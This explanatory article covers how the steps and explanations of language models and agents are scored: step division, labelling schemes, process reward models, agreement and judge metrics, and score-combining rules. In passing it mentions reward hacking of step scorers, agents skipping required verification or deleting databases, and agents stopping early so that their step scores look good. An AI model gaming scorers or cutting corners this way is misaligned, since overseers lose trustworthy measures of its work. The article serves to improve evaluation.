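# Scoring the Steps and Explanations of Language Models in Multi-Step Reasoning and Agent Tasks

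## What is scored besides the final answer

A large language model is a program that generates text, and people now use these models for problems that take many steps, such as proving a theorem, finding a security flaw in a program, or working out why an online service went down. This work usually gets an outcome score, for which a grader compares the final answer with a known correct one, or runs a repaired program against its tests, and counts the successes. Outcome scoring takes little effort and people rarely dispute the results, but two models can earn the same score in very different ways, and a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps.

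Process evaluation scores the intermediate steps a model writes down, the reasons it gives for a verdict, and the actions it takes on a computer. The terminology is still inconsistent. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) complain in their survey of the methods, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that researchers keep producing new scorers and datasets without agreeing on what the scores should measure.

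### The parts of an output

When given a question, a model usually writes a reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate steps, before giving a final answer that a grader can compare with the correct one. A step is whatever unit of the trace gets a label, often a sentence or a paragraph. Deciding how to divide a trace into steps is a separate problem.

Many tasks also call for an explanation written for the reader, such as "This function is unsafe because it copies the user's input without checking its length." A trace or explanation may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it does, whether or not its steps are correct.

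An agent is a language model that works with tools. It runs a command or fills in a form, reads the result, and decides what to do next. The full record of a run is its trajectory, which includes the agent's messages, its actions, and the observations (what the environment returned). Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent reports in its last message. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

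### A right answer from two wrong steps

A shop sells pens at $3 each, with 25% off. What do 12 pens cost? Suppose a model writes three steps:

1. 12 × 3 = 33
2. 25% of 33 is 6
3. 33 − 6 = 27

The final answer of $27 is correct. The full price is $36 and the discount is $9, but the model calculated $33 and $6. Both numbers are $3 too low, so the errors cancelled in the subtraction. The discount is also wrong for a price of $33, since a quarter of 33 is 8.25. Only the subtraction in the last line is correct arithmetic.

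That last line depends on both of the lines before it, which is easy to miss when a trace looks like a plain list. For this reason, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) draws traces as graphs, with arrows from earlier steps to the later ones that rely on them. The paper argues that existing methods mostly check the final answer alone or score the steps one at a time.

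An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or unsound, which gives four cases. Reasoning is sound here if every step that the answer depends on is correct. The counts below are invented, for two systems that each attempt 100 problems.

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | System A: 76; System B: 44 | System A: 4; System B: 36 |
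| **Answer wrong** | System A: 2; System B: 2 | System A: 18; System B: 18 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish System A from System B. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but System A's reasoning is sound for 95% of its correct answers (76 of 80), compared with 55% (44 of 80) for System B.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites memorisation and over-optimisation as reasons why models with quite different reasoning abilities can have similar accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). A model whose training data included a problem can produce the answer regardless of the reasoning it writes first.

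The pen trace belongs in the top right cell. The annotation scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels such a case "lucky_guess", which covers right answers with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. A separate label covers traces that seem to start from the answer and make up the reasons afterwards.

Some responses do fall in the bottom left cell. A model can work out 27 correctly and then write $72 as its answer. The answer key can also be wrong or too narrow. Anthropic's guide describes such a case from a test of customer-service agents, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer.

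The definition of "sound" also involves a decision about whether to penalize errors that the model later corrects. Suppose the model writes 12 × 3 = 33, then notices the slip, writes 36 and continues correctly. By the definition above, the trace is sound because the answer doesn't rest on the 33, but many step-by-step scorers would still mark it down. Lee and Hockenmaier call this an open problem because most existing measures were designed for short, tidy traces, while newer models produce long ones with hesitation, backtracking and self-correction.

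### Four criteria for a step

A step can have faults other than the arithmetic errors discussed so far. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the literature's criteria for judging steps into four groups: factuality, validity, coherence and utility.

Factuality is whether a reliable source supports the facts in a step. Groundedness is a narrower form of factuality that requires the step to agree with the question and the evidence supplied with it. If a document in the question gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the step gives 1789, the step is ungrounded. A step in the pen problem that begins "the pens cost $4 each" is also ungrounded. Factuality also covers facts that the model has to draw from its training, which are harder to check, particularly when they are common sense that nobody has written down.

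A step is valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. Some researchers require that the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. In mathematics, validity mostly depends on whether the calculation is right, and a step stating that 12 × 3 = 33 is invalid under any of these definitions.

A step is coherent if the trace has already stated everything the step relies on. A trace that opens with "taking off the $9 leaves $27" fails this test even if nothing in it is false, because it never derives the 9, though a reader could work it out from the question. Shuffling the steps of a good trace produces the same kind of failure. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria because all writers skip what they consider obvious. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a sentence from a collection of science explanations, to the effect that a part of something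 is present in that thing. One group of annotators marked it as a necessary step and another group did not.

A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. "Two customers could split the order and take 6 pens each" is true but doesn't help find the price. Banfi and colleagues similarly label whether a step is relevant, redundant or irrelevant separately from whether it is correct.

The four example steps score as follows, if utility means that the step belongs to a correct solution.

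| Step | Groundedness | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pens cost $4 each, so 12 cost $48" | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| "12 × 3 = 33" | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| "Taking off the $9 leaves $27" (as the opening step) | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| "Two customers could take 6 pens each" | passes | passes | passes | fails |

A step's utility can also be defined by how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step many times, rather than by comparison with a known solution. Lee and Hockenmaier explain that this method is appealing because it needs only the correct final answer, not human labels or a worked solution.

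The first line of the pen trace contains an error, 12 × 3 = 33. If the model then correctly calculates 25% of 33 as 8.25, it will subtract and get $24.75, which is wrong. If it miscalculates 25% of 33 as 6, it will get $27, the correct answer. The miscalculation therefore has the higher utility, unless the model goes back and corrects the first line. Scoring steps by utility rewards luck, as accuracy does for final answers, so a scorer trained on these scores learns something other than how to spot mistakes.

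### Precision, recall and the other summary figures

Many tasks end in a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Accuracy is a poor summary when one verdict is much rarer than the other, so researchers report other metrics.

The definitions start from four counts, set out in scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, part of the manual for a software library for machine learning. A true positive is a flawed piece of code that the system flags, and a false positive is a harmless one that it flags. A false negative is a flaw it misses, and a true negative is harmless code it leaves alone. Writing TP, FP and FN for the first three counts:

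- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are flawed.
- **Recall** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of flawed items that the system flags.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

Suppose a system reviews 100 pieces of code, 40 of which are flawed. It flags 40 pieces, and 32 of those are flawed. Precision and recall are both 32/40, or 0.8, and so is F1. If the system's explanation names the wrong flaw in 12 of the 32 correctly flagged pieces, all three scores are still 0.8. If the grader also requires a correct explanation, only 20 pieces count as correctly flagged, and all three scores drop to 0.5.

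The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is used to score systems that output a number, such as a confidence, instead of a yes or no. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no.

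Cohen's kappa measures how much two people who label the same items agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If two annotators sort 100 traces into sound and unsound and agree on 84, kappa depends on how often they used each label. It is 0.68 if each called half of the traces sound, because chance agreement is 0.5, but only 0.11 if each called 90 of them sound, because chance agreement rises to 0.82. According to scikit-learn, a kappa above 0.8 is generally considered good agreement, and a value of zero or below is considered no better than random labelling.

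When precision, recall, F1 and AUROC are computed on final-answer verdicts, they depend only on the rows of the two-by-two table. They treat a right answer the same whether its reasoning is sound or unsound, and they do the same for wrong answers. Kappa has the same gap when two people check only final answers. Because the gap comes from the labels, the same formulas can be applied to step labels instead. With "wrong step" as the positive class, recall becomes the share of wrong steps that a scorer catches. Kappa then measures how well two annotators agree on which steps are wrong, but it counts an error they both miss as agreement.

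### Who needs the finer score

For a customer who only wants to know the price of 12 pens, an answer of $27 is equally useful however the model reached it. Scoring the steps takes more work than scoring the answer, because a person or another model has to read all of them, and it is worth doing only where the steps have some use or effect of their own.

People often act on a model's explanation. The shopkeeper who copies the pen trace into the accounts will record a discount of $6 when the shop gave $9. A programmer who receives a correct warning about a piece of code, but with the wrong reason, may repair a line that was fine and leave the flaw in place. Both use the model's verdict mainly to decide where to look.

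Traces also become training data, and a developer who keeps every trace with a right answer will keep the pen trace, including its error, 12 × 3 = 33. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) studies which traces a "student" model learns from best. It includes a prompt for an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output. The judge grades each trace from 0 to 1. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 are for reasoning that is generally on track but has a flaw such as a minor factual error or a leap that the reader has to fill in.

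A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a numeric reward. If the reward depends only on the answer, the pen trace receives the full reward. Scoring the steps can help, but Lee and Hockenmaier warn that if a scorer responds to superficial features such as length, the model will learn to produce those features (reward hacking). A bad step scorer can therefore do damage that a plain answer check would not.

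An agent's steps are actions that change its environment over many turns, so its mistakes can spread and compound, as Anthropic notes. In one of the guide's made-up examples, a support agent handles a refund. The evaluation checks the final state, in which the refund is processed and the ticket resolved, and separately checks that the agent verified the customer's identity. If the customer is genuine, an agent that skips verification leaves the same final state as a careful one, but it might refund a fraudster next time, and the shop might not get that money back. Other mistakes can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person or deleting a database that has no backup, and a check of the final state will miss them unless its designer thought to look for them.

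## Dividing an output into steps, labelling them and computing a score

Scoring a trace step by step involves dividing the text into steps, labelling them and computing a score from the labels. Choices made at each stage can change the score of the same trace.

### Cutting the text

The simplest rules split the output at every sentence or blank line. They work if the model writes in a regular format, so Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line. Xia, Li and colleagues (*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, 2024) used the "Step 1:" markers that some models already write, and split the other outputs at blank lines.

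A model's format depends heavily on the examples it learned from, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, so a single splitting rule produces steps of very different sizes. In *ProcessBench*, a test set of mathematical solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions had so many blank lines that the steps were fragments, while others put several inferences into one long paragraph. They replaced every line break with a space and asked another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert a blank line after each complete step. The model also changed the wording in under 0.5% of cases, so they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. Another method is semantic role labelling, which identifies who does what to whom and so can split a long sentence into several claims.

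Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *LSR-BEN* with 15 models' solutions to science and logic questions. They asked Qwen3-32B to insert the breaks between steps, then checked 360 samples by hand and found that the steps were more even in size and less often incomplete.

The pen problem shows what this kind of reformatting does to a score. Suppose the model had written: "Pens cost $3 each. We need 12. 12 × 3 = 33. There is 25% off. 25% of 33 is 6. 33 − 6 = 27." A rule that cuts at full stops gives six steps. A model that looks for complete steps would probably join each calculation to the facts it uses, which gives three. If a step counts as right when everything in it is correct, the scores are:

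| Division | Right steps | Share right | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sentences | 4 of 6 | 67% | Step 3 |
| Three complete steps | 1 of 3 | 33% | Step 1 |
| One paragraph | 0 of 1 | 0% | Step 1 |

Restating the question earns credit in the first row but not in the others. It is therefore hard to compare two systems with different writing habits by their share of correct steps unless their outputs are divided into steps in the same way.

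The division also affects how hard it is to judge the trace. If the trace is a single paragraph, a judge only has to decide whether it contains an error, and a random guess will be right half the time. If it is split into six sentences, there are seven possible answers, one for each sentence and one for "no error". Steps can also be too short to judge, since a fragment such as "We need 12" contains no inference to check.

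Agents' trajectories are easier to divide into steps because the log already separates each message or action from the next. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each message the agent writes.

### Right, wrong and wrong by inheritance

The simplest scheme labels each step right or wrong. The third line of the pen trace, 33 − 6 = 27, is hard to label this way because the arithmetic is correct but both 33 and 6 are wrong.

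An annotator who judges only local validity would accept a step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong value. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) treats such a step as wrong in a prompt for an LLM judge. In the prompt's worked example, a solution for 15% of 80 calculates 0.15 × 80 = 120 (it should be 12), then concludes, "Therefore the answer is 120." The prompt tells the judge to give both steps the lowest score, the second because it carries the wrong value forward.

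Papers differ on whether an error makes later steps incorrect. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look for the first significant error, and every step after it counts as incorrect. A significant error is a step that is incorrect or that makes the right solution unreachable unless it is revised. Fan and colleagues carry an error forward only to steps that depend on it, and stop when the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. In *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, an earlier error does not automatically make an unchanged later step wrong.

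These rules give different results if a fourth line is added to the pen trace, "Two customers could take 6 pens each", which is true and doesn't depend on the earlier mistakes.

| Scheme | 12 × 3 = 33 | 25% of 33 is 6 | 33 − 6 = 27 | Two customers could take 6 pens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step judged locally | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Everything after the first error is wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
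| Errors pass to dependent steps | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| First error only | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Three values, errors pass to dependent steps | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Error type | calculation | calculation | none | none |

The share of correct steps is 50%, 0% and 25% in the first three rows. Local labels are the most useful for repairing a solution because they show which steps contain a mistake of their own. Propagated labels make more sense when the scores will be used to train a model or choose between solutions, since a correct subtraction of two wrong numbers deserves little reward.

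Fan and colleagues tested propagation by having three judges choose the best of eight runs by an agent. With propagation, two judges picked a successful run more often (64.2% against 50.9% without it, and 58.5% against 52.8%) and the third less often (49.1% against 52.8%). These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so the two smaller differences would be only two or three tasks each.

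Propagation assumes that later steps rely on earlier ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into models' traces. One trace contained 3 + 4 = 6 and concluded $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently like this on 55% to 78% of the grade-school problems with inserted errors. Propagation would mark these correct answers wrong if it treated them as dependent on the trace. This is mostly a problem for tampered traces, since silent recovery occurred in under 2% of cases when the researchers left the traces alone.

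### Other labelling schemes

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error, which avoids the question of whether later steps inherit it. In their example, a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, then does valid algebra with the wrong value. Experts could disagree about whether the later steps are correct, but the first mistake is usually clearer. Labelling only the first error leaves the second miscalculation in the pen trace unrecorded. *MPBench* (2025) tests finding the first error separately from finding all errors, and argues that training requires the latter.

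Some schemes add a third label for steps that are correct but don't help. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels steps GOOD, OK or BAD, where OK covers restatements and encouragement such as "Good job!" A step that leads nowhere can still be GOOD if it was sensible to try. BAD includes any step that would take extensive effort to verify, even if it isn't false. In Fan and colleagues' scheme for agents, 0 covers reasonable exploration and failures outside the agent's control, such as a valid web address that returns an error.

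Error types record what went wrong as well as where. Sun and colleagues use five:

- **Knowledge-based:** the step brings in outside knowledge that is incorrect.
- **Factual:** the step contradicts the information given, so it is ungrounded in the terms used earlier.
- **Computational:** the arithmetic is wrong, as in the first two lines of the pen trace.
- **Logical:** the conclusion doesn't follow from what is known.
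- **Other:** anything else.

Error types have to suit the task. *BioPRM*, for example, sorts errors in a protocol by whether they concern the action, the object, a parameter such as temperature, or the state of the materials. Zheng and colleagues listed four error types to help their annotators but didn't ask them to record which one applied, because they considered the sorting intractable.

If the steps form a dependency graph, with arrows between them as in Banfi and colleagues' work, a program can work out the propagated labels from the local ones, because a step inherits an error from any wrong step that points to it. Lee and Hockenmaier show how all four criteria can be checked mechanically if the reference solution is also a graph and each step is drawn as an arrow between two quantities. A step is grounded if the quantities it needs are in the question, valid if it relates them correctly,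 coherent if the arrows come in a workable order, and useful if the reference contains the same arrow. This works for simple word problems, but Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that it extends to common-sense reasoning or harder mathematics, where there may be no obvious graph.

Even after a labelling scheme is chosen, people can disagree about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and marks the first step that is not justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A true but unexplained step is therefore an error in *LeanPRM* but acceptable in ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference accounts for most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench. The number of times the model flagged a step too early rose from 158 to 379 during training, which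 is consistent with that explanation, but nobody has checked whether the flagged steps really lacked a justification. Automatic checking can also mislabel steps. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics is sound, but the step gets the wrong label because the translation gives a theorem's name in a form that Lean doesn't accept.

### PRM800K and what agreement measures

Large-scale human labelling of steps began with PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The team used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which gives a numeric score to each step.

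The instructions define three labels. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step is all of these and also makes progress. Any other step is negative. In the first phase, labellers chose among alternative next steps and could write their own if all were bad, but solutions often fell into long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, which produced most of the data, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This kept labelling costs down and simplified the comparison with training on final answers alone.

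For PRM800K, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM, because these would improve it the most. Only about 14% of the solutions end correctly. The proportions of positive and negative labels are therefore a poor measure of how often the model usually made mistakes.

Before joining the second phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test. This match rate measures whether a labeller follows the researchers' understanding of the instructions, while agreement between two labellers measures whether different people apply the instructions in the same way. Neither measure shows that the labels are correct, since people can share a misunderstanding.

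Agreement figures depend heavily on the labelling procedure. Fan and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 53%. Their annotators could see labels from three language models while they worked. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without that help, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. In *LSR-BEN*, all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of solutions, but this was after those who disagreed had read each other's labels and reasons and had two rounds to revise their own labels.

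*LSR-BEN* and *ProcessBench* also discard solutions on which the annotators can't agree. *LSR-BEN* drops about 15% of its solutions and *ProcessBench* about 30%, including a few dropped for other reasons. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the remaining cases are probably easier, so a judge may score better on them than it would on everything a model writes.

Agreement also depends on what the label measures. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a stronger model to check another model's labels for the steps of a search-and-answer system. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether the passage gave useful new information. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate. It still makes sense that judges agree more about whether an answer is correct than about whether a thought was useful.

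### Scoring a judge against the labels

Once there are reference labels, they can be used to test an automatic judge. Three formulas are common.

**Step accuracy** = steps on which the judge's label matches the reference ÷ all steps

**First-error accuracy** = solutions on which the judge and the reference give the same first error, or both find none ÷ all solutions

**ProcessBench F1** = 2ab / (a + b)

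Here *a* is the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it has to name exactly the right step, and *b* is its accuracy on error-free solutions, where it has to report no error. This F1 is the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*, not of precision and recall like the F1 defined earlier.

Suppose a judge assesses five solutions, and the reference labels follow the rule that everything after the first error is wrong.

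| Solution | Steps | First error (reference) | First error (judge) | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen trace | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | none | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 10 | none | none | 10 |
| E | 5 | none | none | 5 |

The judge's labels match on 27 of 30 steps, so its step accuracy is 90%. It gets the first error right for C, D and E, so its first-error accuracy is 60%. It locates the error in only one of the three flawed solutions (*a* = 33%) and passes both error-free ones (*b* = 100%), which gives an F1 of 50%.

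Step accuracy is the highest because most steps are easy, and it gives long solutions more weight. Solution B contributes five matches even though the judge missed its error. First-error accuracy gives every solution the same weight but depends on the share that are flawed. Of the 1,000 solutions in ProcessBench's Olympiad-level Omni-MATH set, 759 are flawed and 241 are error-free. A judge that never reports an error would have a first-error accuracy of 24.1% on that set and 90% on a set where nine in ten solutions are error-free. Its F1 would be 0 on both because *a* is 0. A judge that reports an error in every solution also has an F1 of 0, because *b* is 0.

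Some real judges come close to this. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct was right on 98.3% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions and 0.9% of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 1.8%. Its first-error accuracy over both groups together works out to about 24%.

Both first-error measures give credit only if the judge identifies the exact step where the first error occurs. In the table, the judge noticed a problem in the pen trace one line late and got no more credit than if it had missed it. Sun and colleagues therefore also report how often a judge flags a step before the true first error and how often it passes that error without a flag. The judge in the table flagged none of the three flawed solutions too early, but passed the first error without a flag in two of them.

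A PRM gives each step a number, so researchers have to choose a cut-off before using these formulas. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and treats the first step below it as the error. Other researchers pick the cut-off that gives the best F1 on a small labelled sample. The choice of sample can affect the result. One PRM's F1 on one of ProcessBench's Olympiad-level sets rose from 22.9% to 27.1% when Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off on that set instead of on grade-school problems.

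### Combining step scores

PRMs are often used to choose among many solutions to the same problem, known as best-of-N selection, which requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) stresses that the combining rule is separate from the PRM, because the same step scores can produce different rankings under different rules.

The main candidates are the product, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) and the minimum.

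| Step scores | Product | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine at 0.95, one at 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.1 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product has the clearest interpretation. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But it penalizes length even if no single step is doubtful, as the third row shows, so it suits a choice between solutions of similar length. A three-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45 and would rank above the solution with twenty good steps.

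Leaving out a step can also raise the product. If one of ten steps scored 0.95 is removed and the other scores stay the same, the product rises from 0.60 to 0.63, while the geometric mean doesn't change. In practice, the other scores may change because the argument now has a gap. *StrictPRMBench* tested this by deleting a necessary step, rescoring the solution and comparing it again with the other candidate solutions. On its measure of how often the selection flips, the product did worse than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark.

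The minimum step score suits tasks in which one bad step invalidates the whole solution, such as a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses it for this reason, although the mean did slightly better in its experiments. *AdaRubric* (2026), a system for grading agents, uses a weighted mean by default but recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks where any failed step is disqualifying. An agent that deletes the wrong database should score poorly even if all its other steps are good. The drawback of the minimum is that a good solution can get a low score because the PRM underrated a single step.

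The mean is useful for comparing average quality, such as when checking whether one version of a system writes better steps than the last, and errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. It works badly for accepting or rejecting solutions, because a solution that is almost certainly wrong can still have a mean as high as 0.87. The geometric mean falls further when one score is low, and it has no built-in penalty for length. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best among several rules. Another rule it tested divides the position of the first error by the number of steps, which is useful for measuring how far a solver gets before going wrong.

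Some systems use only the last step's score. This makes sense if the PRM bases that score on the whole solution, but it is risky if the PRM scores each step locally, because the score can then miss earlier errors. The last line of the pen trace, for example, is correct arithmetic and would score well.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on what the score is used for. When Lightman and colleagues picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, they got the right answer 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step with the product when picking from eight solutions, and average accuracy differed by at most a point for the models it tested. Both experiments count only right final answers, so they can't show which rule is better at avoiding solutions like the pen trace.

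Xia and colleagues tested that on 159 solutions that all had the right answer, 83 of which contained a wrong step. They say the minimum beats both means by a large margin. But their figures for the minimum in this comparison are identical to their results for locating wrong steps, which is a different task from recognizing flawed solutions. Using their results for whole solutions instead, the minimum still beats the geometric mean for six of seven PRMs, by between 0.5 and 6 points of AUROC. The minimum is probably the better rule for recognizing flawed solutions, but by less than they say.

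### Redundancy, and systems that stop early

A solution can be correct from start to finish and still be full of padding. Xia and colleagues' method, ReasonEval, gives redundancy its own score. A PRM trained on PRM800K estimates the probability that a step is positive, neutral or negative, and two scores follow:

- **Validity** = P(positive) + P(neutral)
- **Redundancy** = P(neutral)

Suppose the three probabilities for "Two customers could take 6 pens each" are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Its validity is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and its redundancy is 0.7. For "12 × 3 = 33" the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, giving a validity of 0.1 and a redundancy of 0.05. Low redundancy is therefore a good sign only if validity is high. For a whole solution, ReasonEval takes the minimum validity and the maximum redundancy, so one useless step is enough to mark the solution as redundant.

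A single score for validity and redundancy would not show which fault a step has, and the two need different fixes. An editor can delete a redundant step, but has to correct an invalid one and then check everything that depends on it. *PRMBench* (2025) has judges give each step separate scores for validity and redundancy, both from −1 to 1.

Redundancy is harder to detect than errors. ReasonEval's AUROC for whole solutions was between 62.7% and 65.6% for redundancy, depending on the underlying model, and between 79.5% and 90.8% for errors. Redundancy also may not always be bad. Recalculating 12 × 3 adds nothing if the first result was right, but it would have corrected the error in the pen trace.

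The scores were still useful for choosing training data. Xia and colleagues removed solutions with low validity or high redundancy from a set of 10,000, leaving 57%. A model trained on the remaining solutions solved 22.0% of test problems, compared with 22.2% for one trained on the full set and 20.0% for one trained on a random 57%.

The researchers also used validity to estimate what share of right answers came with at least one wrong step. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 was much more accurate than the older and larger WizardMath-70B (31.0% against 18.7%), but the share of its right answers with a wrong step was almost the same (16.7% against 16.5%). Human checks of two other models' solutions gave shares within three percentage points of the automatic estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had used the same checks to help choose the cut-off.

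None of these scores measures whether a system completed the task. Suppose one agent takes ten steps and makes a mistake at the sixth that spoils the rest, while another takes two correct steps and gives up. Neither completes the task, but 50% of the first agent's steps are correct, compared with 100% of the second's. Propagation widens the gap because an agent that continues after a mistake has more steps labelled wrong. The product of the step scores also favours short attempts. If each step scores 0.95, the agent that gave up scores 0.90, while one that completed all ten steps correctly scores 0.60.

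Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had the lowest success rate of their five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. They give this as a reason to use first-error accuracy, but that metric measures how well a judge finds mistakes and doesn't show whether an agent stopped early. A simpler safeguard is to report the success rate and average number of steps alongside the share of correct steps.

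## How automatic scorers judge a step

Labelling steps by hand is slow, so researchers usually use automatic scorers. These scorers differ mainly in what they compare a step with, such as a worked solution, the steps before it or the final answer. That choice determines which mistakes a scorer can detect.

### Similarity to a reference text

The simplest method compares a model's text with a human-written solution. Early versions count shared words. Later versions compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

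Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, built a set of 18 scores for reasoning traces, many of which use this measure. The basic quantity is the alignment of a step *h* with a text made of the sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

**Alignment** = [1 + the largest cos(*h*, *s*ⱼ)] / 2

The formula finds the sentence most similar to the step and rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1. If a step has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with the three sentences of a reference solution, its alignment is 0.9. The scores fall into four groups:

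- **Semantic alignment** compares individual steps or words with the question or the reference. One score averages the alignment of every step with the question. Golovneva and colleagues call it "faithfulness", but it measures groundedness.
- **Semantic similarity** compares whole texts, and also looks for steps that paraphrase an earlier one.
- **Logical inference** looks for contradictions among the steps or between a step and the question.
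- **Language coherence** covers grammar and how predictable the wording is to a small language model.

Most of the scores need only the question and the trace, but some also need a reference solution. Of these, "Redundancy" is the lowest alignment of any step in the trace with the reference, and "Missing Step" is the lowest alignment of any reference step with the trace. Higher values are better for both.

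These two scores can penalize a correct solution for using different steps from the reference. Suppose the reference for the pen problem calculates the full price of $36, then the discount of $9, then the answer of $27. A model might instead write "25% off $3 is $2.25" and "12 × 2.25 = 27", which is correct and shorter. But its first step has no close match in the reference, and the reference's $9 discount has no close match in the trace, so both scores are lower.

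Similarity is also unreliable when a small change makes a statement false. "12 × 3 = 33" and "12 × 3 = 36" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Golovneva and colleagues tried to correct this by training their embedding model on correct solutions and on copies with inserted errors. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that equals 2 × AUROC − 1 for detecting whether an error is present. On ASDIV, a set of arithmetic problems with one-step solutions, the training raised the highest Somers' D in the alignment group from 0.52 to 0.88. However, the embedding model had seen similar inserted errors in training, and correlations were generally lower for the errors that people found in models' own traces.

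The scores also have no single cut-off that works for every dataset. A cut-off of about 0.95 separated intact solutions from those with a repeated step on one dataset, but it would have flagged nearly every solution in another, including the intact ones.

Researchers still use ROSCOE. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* used it to score four recent models' solutions to 125 grade-school mathematics problems each, and their groundedness scores all fell between 0.81 and 0.83. The models may be equally well grounded, or the score may no longer distinguish them.

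### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, use such a model to check steps without a reference solution, partly because a problem may have more than one good solution. They split each step into claims, treat one as the conclusion and the others as premises, and compute two scores:

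**Correctness within the step** = P(the premises entail the conclusion)

**Consistency with earlier steps** = 1 − the largest P(an earlier statement contradicts the conclusion)

The earlier statements come from the question and the conclusions of previous steps. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to explain what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth. It states that the Moon is a kind of moon and Earth is a kind of planet, then concludes that both are planets. The premises don't entail this conclusion, so the step should score low for correctness. The whole trace gets the score of its worst step.

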